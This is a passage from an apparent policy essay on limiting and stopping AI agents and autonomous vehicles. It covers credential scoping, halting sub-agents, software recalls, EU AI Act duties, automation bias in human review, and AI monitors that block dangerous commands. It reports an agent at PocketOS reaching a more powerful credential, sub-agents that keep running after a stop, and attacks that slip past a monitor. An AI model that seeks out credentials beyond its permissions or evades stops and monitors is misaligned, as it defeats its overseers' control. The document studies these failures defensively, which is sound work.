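Separate passwords for test and live systems would probably have prevented the July accident, because an agent that has only the test password can't alter the live database by mistake. They would not have been enough at PocketOS, where the agent could reach a more powerful credential. A deployer that narrows an agent's permissions therefore has to search for other credentials the agent could find, and make sure the agent can't edit its own permissions. The deployer should then try the forbidden action from the agent's account and confirm that the action fails.

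Access controls are also crude. They can stop the server agent from restarting a particular machine, but not from restarting it for a bad reason. A rule such as "wait if a doctor is in the middle of an entry" may have to remain an instruction, because no access right corresponds to it. Instructions are suitable for choices that the access controls permit, as long as the deployer could tolerate the agent ignoring them.

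### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

Suppose the hosting company's agent is moving the hospital's records to a new database. It copies the records, switches the hospital's software to the new database, and deletes the old one. An engineer who stops the agent could find the records in any of three conditions.

| Moment of the stop | Condition of the records | What the engineer can do |
|---|---|---|
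| During the copying | The old database is complete and the new one is partial | Discard the copy |
| After the switch | The newest entries exist only in the new database | Stay with the new one, or copy those entries back first |
| During the deletion | The new database is complete and the old one is damaged | Continue with the new one, because only a backup could restore the old one |

In the second case, an engineer who assumes that "stop" means "go back to how things were" would lose the newest entries. In a hospital, those could include a drug allergy that a doctor recorded an hour ago.

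Databases group changes into transactions, in which either every change takes effect or none does. This works inside one database, but it can't undo an email or a payment. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) describes a method for longer jobs, which divides the job into steps and pairs each step with an action that compensates for it. If the job stops after the third step, the system runs the compensating actions for steps three, two and one, in that order. A refund compensates fairly well for a payment, but an apology compensates poorly for an email that disclosed a patient's diagnosis.

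The method depends on someone having planned the steps in advance, but an AI agent often chooses the next step as it goes. The software around the agent would have to record how to reverse each action before allowing it, and hold any action that can't be reversed until a person approves it. Without that record, the hospital has to wait while an engineer works out from the logs what the agent did.

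The main agent may also have started four sub-agents to copy different groups of records. Stopping the main program does not necessarily stop them, because they may be running on another company's machines, with work already in a queue. The order in which the engineer stops the agents matters too, because many systems automatically replace a worker that fails. If the engineer stops the sub-agents first, the main agent may start four more.

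Credentials can also keep working after the agent is stopped. Many online services accept temporary access tokens until they expire, without checking with the service that issued them. If tokens last an hour and the engineer stops the agent at a random moment, a token will on average stay valid for another 30 minutes, and anything that has a copy can use it during that time. Five-minute tokens would reduce the average to two and a half minutes, but the agent would fail whenever the login service was down for more than five minutes.

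A stop that covers all of this might go as follows:

1. Block new commands at the gate between the agent and its tools.
2. Stop the main agent, then its sub-agents, then any queued or scheduled work.
3. Revoke every credential the agent held, including any it created or passed on.
4. Save the logs and the current state before anyone changes them.
5. Go through the unfinished actions and decide whether to complete, reverse or leave each one.
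6. Restart the essential parts of the work by other means.

The first step needs an exception for actions that are more dangerous half-done than finished, such as an update to the software that starts a server. If the agent is just in the wrong setting, the engineer can let such an action finish within a time limit. If an attacker may be controlling the agent, every extra second could do harm, so it is better to stop the agent at once and repair the damage afterwards.

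### Fallback states that can do harm

A fallback state is the restricted or stopped condition a system enters when its autonomy is reduced. It has to be safe in the setting where the system will use it, and the collision that ended Cruise's service shows how hard this can be. A human-driven car had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of the Cruise car. According to investigators hired by Cruise, the car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

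Pulling over is a sensible response to most side impacts because a car that stops in traffic may cause a second crash. But it was much more dangerous than staying still when a person was under the car. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to such collisions.

Handing a decision to a person can fail as a fallback when many copies of a system need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm it was safe to go. The power cut produced so many requests that the answers came late.

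If 20 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request for approval, together they can answer 40 a minute. That is enough for an ordinary day with ten requests a minute. But if 800 cars send requests within one minute, the last will wait about 20 minutes, perhaps in front of an ambulance. A deployer that plans to fall back on human approval therefore needs enough staff for the worst day, or a second fallback for cars that get no answer.

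The server agent has a simpler fallback, which is to stop restarting servers and phone the engineer on duty. That is safe only if someone answers and the hospital has a standby server or paper records to use in the meantime. The fallback also should not allow an old permission to return by accident, as the standby order for Patriot launchers did in 2003.

### Software recalls that fell short

Owners used to take recalled cars to a garage. Tesla and Waymo can now install a remedy much faster by sending new software to a whole fleet, although this doesn't make it easier to find a remedy that works.

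In December 2023, Tesla recalled every car in the United States with Autopilot, about two million of them. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, had investigated crashes in which drivers were not paying enough attention, and concluded that in some circumstances Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that needs supervision. In the recall, Tesla made warnings larger on some models and checked drivers more strictly after they switched Autopilot on and when they were near traffic signals away from highways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost access to Autopilot for a week. Tesla also offered a simpler way to switch Autopilot on and off, to reduce confusion about what the car was controlling.

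The regulator opened a new inquiry four months later. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), investigators told Tesla they had identified 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software. In nine, the car hit something or someone in its path. Six were losses of control on slippery roads, and in five the driver accidentally cancelled the steering while the cruise control stayed on. The simpler control was meant to prevent this last kind of crash, but on cars already sold it was off by default, and drivers could switch it on or off even while driving. When investigators covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference in when the old and new software began giving warnings.

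The twenty crashes could represent a large fall in the crash rate, so they do not show that the recall failed. To find out, NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven each week with and without the new software. The test with the covered camera is better evidence of a weakness, though only for drivers whose camera can't see them. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* reports that Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of driverless cars, doubted that Tesla had done much analysis to show the changes would help. The regulator could still have required Tesla to limit where Autopilot works. The recall instead left Autopilot available away from highways and required more of the people supervising it, whose performance is a separate problem.

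Waymo twice took its cars off freeways in 2026 while it looked for a remedy, then had to do so again. Waymo's own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the first part of these events, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) covers the autumn incidents.

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past closure signs into construction zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
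| 18 May | Seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into closed lanes | Waymo restricted freeway driving again |
| 16–29 June | | Waymo updated the software in 3,871 cars and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | |
| 9 November | Three more incidents in closed lanes | California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November |

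The first remedy dealt mainly with closures that road authorities had planned. It did not prevent the May incidents, in which the software either failed to recognise a construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The June update addressed those causes and also made the cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. The first incident in the later recall came 14 weeks after the cars began returning to freeways, so three months without such an incident did not prove that the update had worked.

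Thirteen cars or events appear in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 incidents in the 40 days to 9 November. The June update may still have helped, because the fleet had grown. Both periods begin and end with an incident, so these counts overstate the usual rate. Several cars also made the same mistake on the same day, so those failures were not independent.

A day after the three incidents of 9 November, a Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder as it tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. California then found that Waymo's freeway driving was an imminent hazard. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the state considered the earlier restrictions and corrections as well as the new incidents. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the state changed Waymo's permit to exclude freeways but let its cars continue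 on ordinary streets. Waymo itself extended the freeway ban to its other cities (ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026)). The company then recalled 4,488 cars, and the only remedy so far is to keep them off freeways.

None of the incidents in the autumn caused a collision or an injury. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If this held on freeways, the ban would put passengers who switched to ordinary taxis in more danger. But the figure covers Waymo's driving in general and may not apply to a lane full of road workers, who are at risk even though they aren't passengers.

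The freeway bans stopped the incidents while they lasted. With school buses, Waymo relied on software alone. Its cars stopped for buses with flashing red lights but sometimes set off again too early, as Waymo acknowledged in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Austin's school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while pupils travelled to and from school, but the company declined. Waymo said all the affected cars had the new software by November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after that date, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

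A ban on Waymo's taxis during school hours would have taken rides away from people who needed them at the busiest times of day. It would also have given Waymo time to find out whether the software worked before children had to rely on it.

### Hosted, installed and downloadable systems

How quickly a restriction reaches every copy of a system depends on who controls the copies. Waymo owns its cars, so it could install the June update within two weeks. Tesla's customers own their cars, and the company left part of its remedy for customers to switch on.

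AI models vary in the same way. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can close an account, or withdraw a tool or replace the model for every customer, within minutes or hours. But the developer will rarely know that one customer's servers now hold hospital records, so it can't be expected to notice most context shifts. The deployer also depends on the developer's choices, and can't go back to a version the developer has retired.

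Copies on customers' machines are slower to change. Some machines are offline, and some owners postpone updates because they have tested their equipment with the old version. Suppose 90% of 10,000 copies update in the first week, and half of the remainder in each week after that. After four weeks, 125 copies still have the old software, and they may well be the ones nobody is looking after. A developer can shorten the delay by making each copy renew its licence every day and go into a restricted mode if it can't. But a hospital would then lose some of the software's functions if an internet outage prevented the renewal.

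Nobody can recall an openly downloadable model. The developer may delete the original file, change the licence or publish a safer version, but anyone who has a copy can keep using it and train away its safeguards. Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2024, but other people's copies stayed online. Authorities can still act against a particular misuse, and cloud companies can refuse to run a model, but neither can reach a copy on a private computer.

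A deployer that wants to restrict its own agent will find an open model no harder to control than any other. The deployer controls the credentials, the gate and the off-switch. It can also keep an exact copy of an earlier version indefinitely, and no outside company can change the model without its knowledge. An open model's developer cannot recall it, but this is a problem mainly when the person running the model does not want to stop.

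### Who has to act

California's power over Cruise and Waymo came from permits, which most AI agents do not need. The European Union's AI Act goes further and places duties on the deployers of "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and essential public services.

Under Article 26, such a deployer must follow the developer's instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must inform the developer and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use of the system. After a serious incident, it must inform them immediately. Article 14 requires developers to design a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system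 in a safe state. Deployers that break their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that the European Parliament and member states agreed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most of the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. For now, deployers' duty to suspend a risky system comes mainly from other laws and their contracts.

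The Act also depends on deployers knowing which of their systems it covers. A scheduling assistant that managers gradually start using for decisions about sick leave may enter the high-risk category without anyone buying or installing anything. The employer may also take on the much heavier duties of a developer, because it has changed the system's intended purpose.

Contracts can fill some of the gaps. The hosting company would want its developer to give notice before changing a model, keep the previous version available for a stated period, report serious incidents at other customers, and be reachable at night. The developer would want to hear about new uses and have the right to suspend access in an emergency. Both need to know who pays if a suspension turns out to be unnecessary, since otherwise each has a reason to wait for the other to act.

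The contract with the hospital can discourage restrictions too. If the company promises that the records will be available 99.9% of the time, it is allowed about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If each approval takes ten minutes, a fifth real failure that month would break the promise even if every restart were instant. The company should either negotiate a contract that doesn't count the extra minutes spent on safety checks as downtime, or pay for enough night staff to answer faster.

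In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. It would require the models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, so nobody yet knows how well models would follow it.

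A month later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. This makes the company that runs the model responsible for being able to stop it, which is possible only if the company controls the credentials and sub-agents as well as the main program.

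The two positions work best together. A model that reliably gave up when it was blocked would not have looked for another token at PocketOS, and would leave engineers less to clean up after they stopped it. But training can fail in a setting the developer did not foresee, and a company that relied on it would discover the failure only when the model kept running after being told to stop. If the token had only been able to manage web addresses, PocketOS would have kept its database however the agent behaved.

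## Does putting a person back in charge restore real oversight?

After the hospital contract, the hosting company's managers could make the agent ask an engineer before every restart. This prevents harm only if the engineer notices that a restart is needless and refuses it. In the review formula, c is the share of needless restarts that the engineer catches and refuses in this way. In two 2026 experiments, people supervising coding agents dealt with 14% and 39% of the planted errors.

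### What a reviewer needs

The engineer needs information that does not come from the agent. If the agent reports that a server has stopped responding, an engineer who sees only that report cannot tell whether it is true. The engineer could find out by checking a separate monitoring screen or calling the ward. The engineer also needs time to look, the skill to understand what the screen shows, and the authority to refuse without waking a manager.

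The engineer also must not face more trouble for refusing than for approving. If managers question every refusal that prolongs an outage but never ask about approvals, the engineer will soon learn to approve.

A weakness in any of these can undo the others. If the engineer has the right information for 80% of the bad requests, spots the problem in 80% of those, and feels free to refuse 80% of the ones they spot, they stop only about 51% of the bad requests.

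The reviewer is often also the person who wants the work done, so every refusal delays their own task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an agent's user has to pursue a goal with the agent while judging whether each of its steps is accurate and safe.

### Rare errors and habitual approval

People are bad at watching for rare events. An engineer who answers a request every two minutes sees 240 in an eight-hour shift. If one request in 1,000 is wrong, a mistake turns up about once every four shifts, and reading the others carefully brings no visible benefit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people keep clicking "approve" but stop paying close attention to the requests.

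Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on human oversight with 1,053 paid testers. Each worked with the coding agent in a test environment and answered its permission requests. During the session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

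The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little reason to care about damage. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace these requests with an automatic check. Both are reasons to doubt that professionals would do quite so badly with their own code. The decline within a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had equally little at stake throughout.

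### Deference to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's recommendations. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews experiments that found both in medicine. In one, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

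In a smaller study, ten British breast-screening readers examined scans with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. People supervising an AI can therefore become less watchful when it doesn't flag a problem.

These figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary practice, because the radiologists' decisions affected no patients and neither study used a normal mix of cases. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The effect was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that matched their real work. But a meta-analysis of medical studies, cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found that wrong computer advice made an incorrect judgement 26% more likely.

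Replacing the machine's advice with a colleague's may not help. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. A second reviewer who sees the first one's conclusion could therefore be misled in the same way.

Training may reduce the bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice, and could then change their answer. When an AI gave wrong advice, cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and views on AI. The gap may reflect military training, but people who choose a military academy differ from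 the public in other ways. Both rates are far below the radiologists', perhaps because participants answered before seeing the advice.

Knowing about automation bias does not remove it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to help overseers stay aware of it. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through cases with a language model's advice. Those whose advice contained planted errors reasoned less accurately than the others. The course may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison.

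People can also be too distrustful. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode the system under extreme stress. A manager who just tells reviewers to refuse more often could cause this kind of error.

### Checks that miss the defect

Even reviewers who make an effort may check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic programming skills supervised a coding agent through six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The instructions warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

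In one task, the agent wrote a program to total a customer's charges, but the program ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose this error, because the balance should be zero, but running the supplied example again would not.

The researchers had usable results for 71 cases with a silent defect, and traced how far people got.

| Step | Cases that reached it |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required automatic test | 65 |
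| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Repaired it | 26 |

Participants repaired two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28, or 39%. The biggest loss came when people ran extra checks unrelated to what could go wrong. A deployer that counted how often reviewers ran a test would have judged them diligent in more than nine cases out of ten.

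Asking the reviewers how confident they were would not have helped much either. When they left the defect in place and rated their confidence, 79% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners repaired 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Skills that fade

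Lisanne Bainbridge described a longer-term problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over the routine work through which people keep up their skills, then leaves them to deal with the cases it can't handle. The hosting company's engineers may judge a restart well this year because they used to do restarts themselves, but their successors may never have done one.

The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations before their centres introduced AI. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of examinations done without AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so AI is not the only possible explanation for the drop.

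A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before they had the AI and in 30.0% after they stopped using it. The experienced doctors had found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

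The two studies don't settle whether AI erodes this skill. Neither closely matches the server agent case, because the doctors still did every examination themselves. An engineer who only approves restarts gets much less practice and could lose more skill.

### What usage data leave out

Anthropic reports that, outside experiments, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. When the agent instead presents a plan for the whole task, they reject 39% of the plans.

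The 97% approval rate alone cannot show that many users click through by reflex, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refuses only dangerous requests will approve 99.9% of all requests. The rejected plans are no clearer as evidence, since a user may reject a safe plan because it isn't what they wanted. Only the planted commands showed how many dangerous requests people let through.

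Many users have stopped reviewing actions one by one. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point either turned off all permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off. Experienced users interrupt the agent more often, but not necessarily because they are watching more closely. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because users had received enough help to continue on their own.

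The same study looked at agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the agents' actions. This is an upper limit, because the Claude model that classified the actions sometimes misclassified them as having human involvement. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, so people seemed to be less involved in work that is harder to check.

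These figures leave out interruptions that should have happened but did not. Anthropic also cannot see whether a customer's staff review the work later. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most of the literature consists of conceptual arguments or controlled studies of artificial tasks, and that research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning.

### The cost of reviewing everything

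If the hosting company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to review each one, the reviews take about 333 hours a day, which would require about 42 people working eight-hour days with no breaks. Two minutes may also be too short. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they did not. Part of the difference is time spent repairing the code, but ten minutes is a reasonable estimate for carefully reviewing a difficult change.

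| What people review | Reviews a day | Minutes each | Hours a day | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, briefly | 10,000 | 2 | 333 | 42 |
| Every action, carefully | 10,000 | 10 | 1,667 | 208 |
| A random 2% | 200 | 10 | 33 | 4 |
| Only irreversible actions, if these are 0.8% | 80 | 10 | 13 | 2 |

A company that bought an agent to save labour is unlikely to hire 42 reviewers. If it requires approval for every action and assigns four people, they will have less than 12 seconds to review each one.

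### Using reviewers' attention better

Reviewing only the gravest actions takes the least work of the options in the table, and a large Swedish trial of breast screening supports the idea. Software scored each mammogram for risk, then two radiologists read the high-risk scans and one read most of the rest. This found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read every scan as usual, and it reduced the reading by 44%. But somebody still looked at every scan, whereas if the hosting company sends only some actions to a person, the rest get no human review. The list of grave actions can also go out of date; last year's would not have included restarting a server.

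Random sampling does not depend on such a list. But if one action in 1,000 is wrong, a 2% sample contains a mistake only about once every five days, and a reviewer who catches 39% of mistakes will find one about every 13 days. In that time the agent makes about 130 mistakes. Sampling is useful for measuring common errors and checking work that someone can still undo, but it offers little protection against rare and irreversible errors.

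Slowing the system gives people time to think, though they may not use it. Research on the effect of time pressure is inconclusive, according to *Stuck on Suggestions*. Requiring people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation has better support. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that they then rely on it less. The engineer could look at the server's readings and record a judgement before the agent's request appears. This adds to the delay, which matters when the server really has failed.

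Oversight also depends on how much work it takes to refuse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. If approving takes one click and refusing requires a written explanation, the company is encouraging approval.

To keep staff in practice, the company could have engineers diagnose and restart one server in ten by hand. The colonoscopy studies do not show how much practice is enough, or whether people who still do most of the task need it at all. Engineers will make some mistakes on the manual restarts, so the company should begin with servers where a mistake would do little harm.

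Testing reviewers with planted errors is the only one of these measures that directly shows whether review is working, and it may also improve the review. Halfway through their study, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. The share of silent defects that participants repaired then rose from 28% to 51%. They did not run extra checks more often, but they were better at recognising what the checks revealed. Some of the gain may have come from practice with the tasks, or from learning that the study contained traps.

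The effect may also wear off fast. People repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between, although that second group had only six people. An annual test would be little use if attention fades this quickly.

Planted errors take up reviewers' time, and the software must prevent them from being carried out if a reviewer approves them. A small test is also imprecise. If a team catches 20 of 50 planted errors, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 28% to 54%.

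### AI systems as monitors

A second AI system can check every action without getting tired. Since August 2026, Claude Code has used such a monitor by default for new sessions on individual and small-team plans, instead of asking the user to approve each action. The monitor blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

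In Anthropic's experiment, this monitor blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to testers, and its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer. The testers blocked six of the 116 commands that the monitor missed, so also requiring a person to approve every action would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the monitor. Users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

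The programmer Simon Willison agreed that the monitor is better than constant requests, but pointed out that it let 11% of the dangerous commands through. If ten of the hosting company's 10,000 daily actions were dangerous, a monitor with that miss rate would let through about one a day. Attackers can also look for its weak points. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI safety, tried invented attacks on the monitor. Anthropic then strengthened it, and the share of these attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

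A monitor may also lack the context that the agent lacks. Without information about the hospital, it will treat the restart of a patient-records server as routine. Anthropic improved its own monitor partly by giving it more information about what it was protecting, such as whether a code repository is public. A monitor may also make the same mistakes as the agent, particularly if both run on similar models. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening.

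For these reasons, monitors are best used for routine actions, so that people have time for the serious ones. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses the monitor for all his own coding but personally reviews the agent's comments on other teams' code before it posts them. A person who examines two high-stakes changes in an afternoon is in a much better position to judge them than one who has already clicked through 50 requests.

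### When the reviewer takes the blame

Some critics think nominal oversight is worse than none. A company that puts one engineer's name on 240 approvals a shift gains someone to blame but very little protection. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people can remain formally responsible for an agent's work without understanding it well enough to exercise that responsibility. An Army board recommended reprimanding a Patriot officer in 2003, although the officer had had only seconds to recognise a false target.

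According to Sánchez, a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following an AI system's wrong recommendation, or for ignoring a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims against England's health service has received its first claims in which the use of AI may have played a part.

Even imperfect review stops some errors. If a system attempts ten dangerous actions a day, a reviewer who catches 14% of them stops one or two. Requiring approval also gives other people time to notice a problem and leaves a record of who decided what. But if the reviewer approves a request within a second, others gain almost no time, and the record reveals little about why the reviewer agreed. Sánchez endorses a proposal that doctors record why they accepted or rejected an AI's advice, and the reason can't simply be that the AI gave it. That would be too much work for 240 requests a shift, but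 possible for a few serious ones.

Nominal review does the most harm when managers use it in place of a stronger safeguard. Suppose the server agent malfunctions and orders ten needless restarts in an hour, each causing $4,000 of harm. A reviewer who catches 14% of them reduces the expected loss from $40,000 to $34,400. A cap of two restarts an hour alone reduces it to $8,000. If the company drops the cap because an engineer now approves each restart, the hospital is worse off than with the cap and no reviewer.

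The company can deal with the unfairness by holding the manager who sets the reviewers' workload responsible for the errors they miss. Unlike the engineer on the night shift, that manager can hire people, cut the number of requests or restrict the agent. If the company can't give its reviewers the time and information they need, it should treat the agent as acting alone when deciding what the agent may do.

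## Should autonomy be cut automatically, and when should it be given back?

The manager who ought to restrict the server agent may have reasons to delay. The engineers are busy, the hospital wants its records online, and nobody knows yet whether last night's needless restart was a fluke. A deployer can instead set a trigger, a condition chosen in advance that automatically reduces a system's autonomy when it is met. A trigger is faster than judging each case as it comes up, but it may cut autonomy at the wrong time. With either method, someone later has to decide whether to restore the agent's autonomy, which usually requires more evidence than reducing it.

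### Proposals for stopping a system after harm

Four months after the Minab strike, Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, asked Congress for a "civilian stop rule" on AI-assisted targeting. After credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the military would have to suspend the system in comparable missions, let independent reviewers examine the data and approvals, and publicly explain the system's role. Hudson does not want to ban military AI or treat every civilian death as a crime. The House's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences the choice of targets, but it would not require automatic suspension.

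The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended in its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* that armed forces have a process for suspending decision-support software when they find a problem with its reliability, safety or legal compliance. The software should stay out of use until they have modified, re-tested and re-reviewed it. The ICRC also wants developers to re-test such software whenever its intended use changes, which could detect a change of context before anyone is hurt.

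The ICRC's advice on suspension applies only after someone has found a fault. Hudson's rule would apply earlier, when investigators might not know whether to blame the software, the data or an officer. The ICRC is more specific about what has to happen before a system goes back into use, so the two proposals would work well together.

Hudson compares the stop rule to an "error budget" in software engineering. If a company aims for 99.9% of requests to succeed, its error budget is the other 0.1%. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a template from Google, describes a service that receives a million requests in four weeks and may therefore fail 1,000 of them. If it fails more, the team releases nothing new except urgent fixes and security patches until the service is back within its target.

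An error budget stops changes to the software while the service keeps running. That suits Google, where Thurgood estimates that changes cause roughly 70% of outages. But a context shift usually happens outside the software, so freezing the server agent's code would leave the hospital at just as much risk. A stop rule for AI has to remove a permission instead. It also can't count every failure equally, because a single death may be reason enough to stop.

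How widely the rule would have applied depends on which missions are "comparable". According to Hudson, the Maven system supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. If every strike on a building is comparable to the one on the school, the rule would have withdrawn Maven from much of the war. If only strikes based on old records are comparable, commanders could have kept using it for most targets. Even with Maven suspended, officers could have continued the strikes by hand, using the same outdated database and with fewer people to check it than in earlier wars. A stop rule therefore needs to specify which actions must stop as well as which software.

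### Arguments for and against a trigger

An automatic trigger is most useful when stopping is unpopular. Commanders in the middle of a campaign have strong reasons to wait for an inquiry, which can take most of a year. If credible evidence is enough to trigger a pause, the pause can begin on the first day and the question of blame can be settled later.

An automatic pause after a grave harm can be worthwhile even if the harm usually turns out to be chance and the pause unnecessary. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of doing grave harm in an ordinary 100-day period, and a 63% chance if its context has shifted and made harm ten times as likely each day. If one period in 20 has such a shift, only about a quarter of the periods with grave harm will have one. If a pause prevents $1 million of further harm when the context has shifted and none otherwise, it prevents about $250,000 on average. A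 pause that costs $100,000 would therefore save about $150,000 on average, but one that costs $500,000 would not be worth it.

A more serious objection is that a trigger gives people a reason to hide harm. A unit that reported a civilian death would lose a tool it relied on, but it could keep the tool by dismissing the report as not credible. The RAND assessment found that the American military already demanded stronger evidence than its own standard required, and a stop rule could make this worse. It would help to count reports from outside the organisation and to penalise concealing harm more heavily than causing it by accident. Thurgood's template addresses a mild version of this problem by requiring a team to work on reliability if it miscategorised errors that would otherwise have used up its error budget.

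An opponent who knows the rule can also exploit it. An armed group might put a command post in a clinic, hoping that a strike on it would suspend the other side's software. Someone planning to attack the hosting company could send false fault reports first, so that the agent would be waiting for human approval when the attack began. The company could require evidence from two independent sources before the trigger applies, but that would delay the pause when the harm is real.

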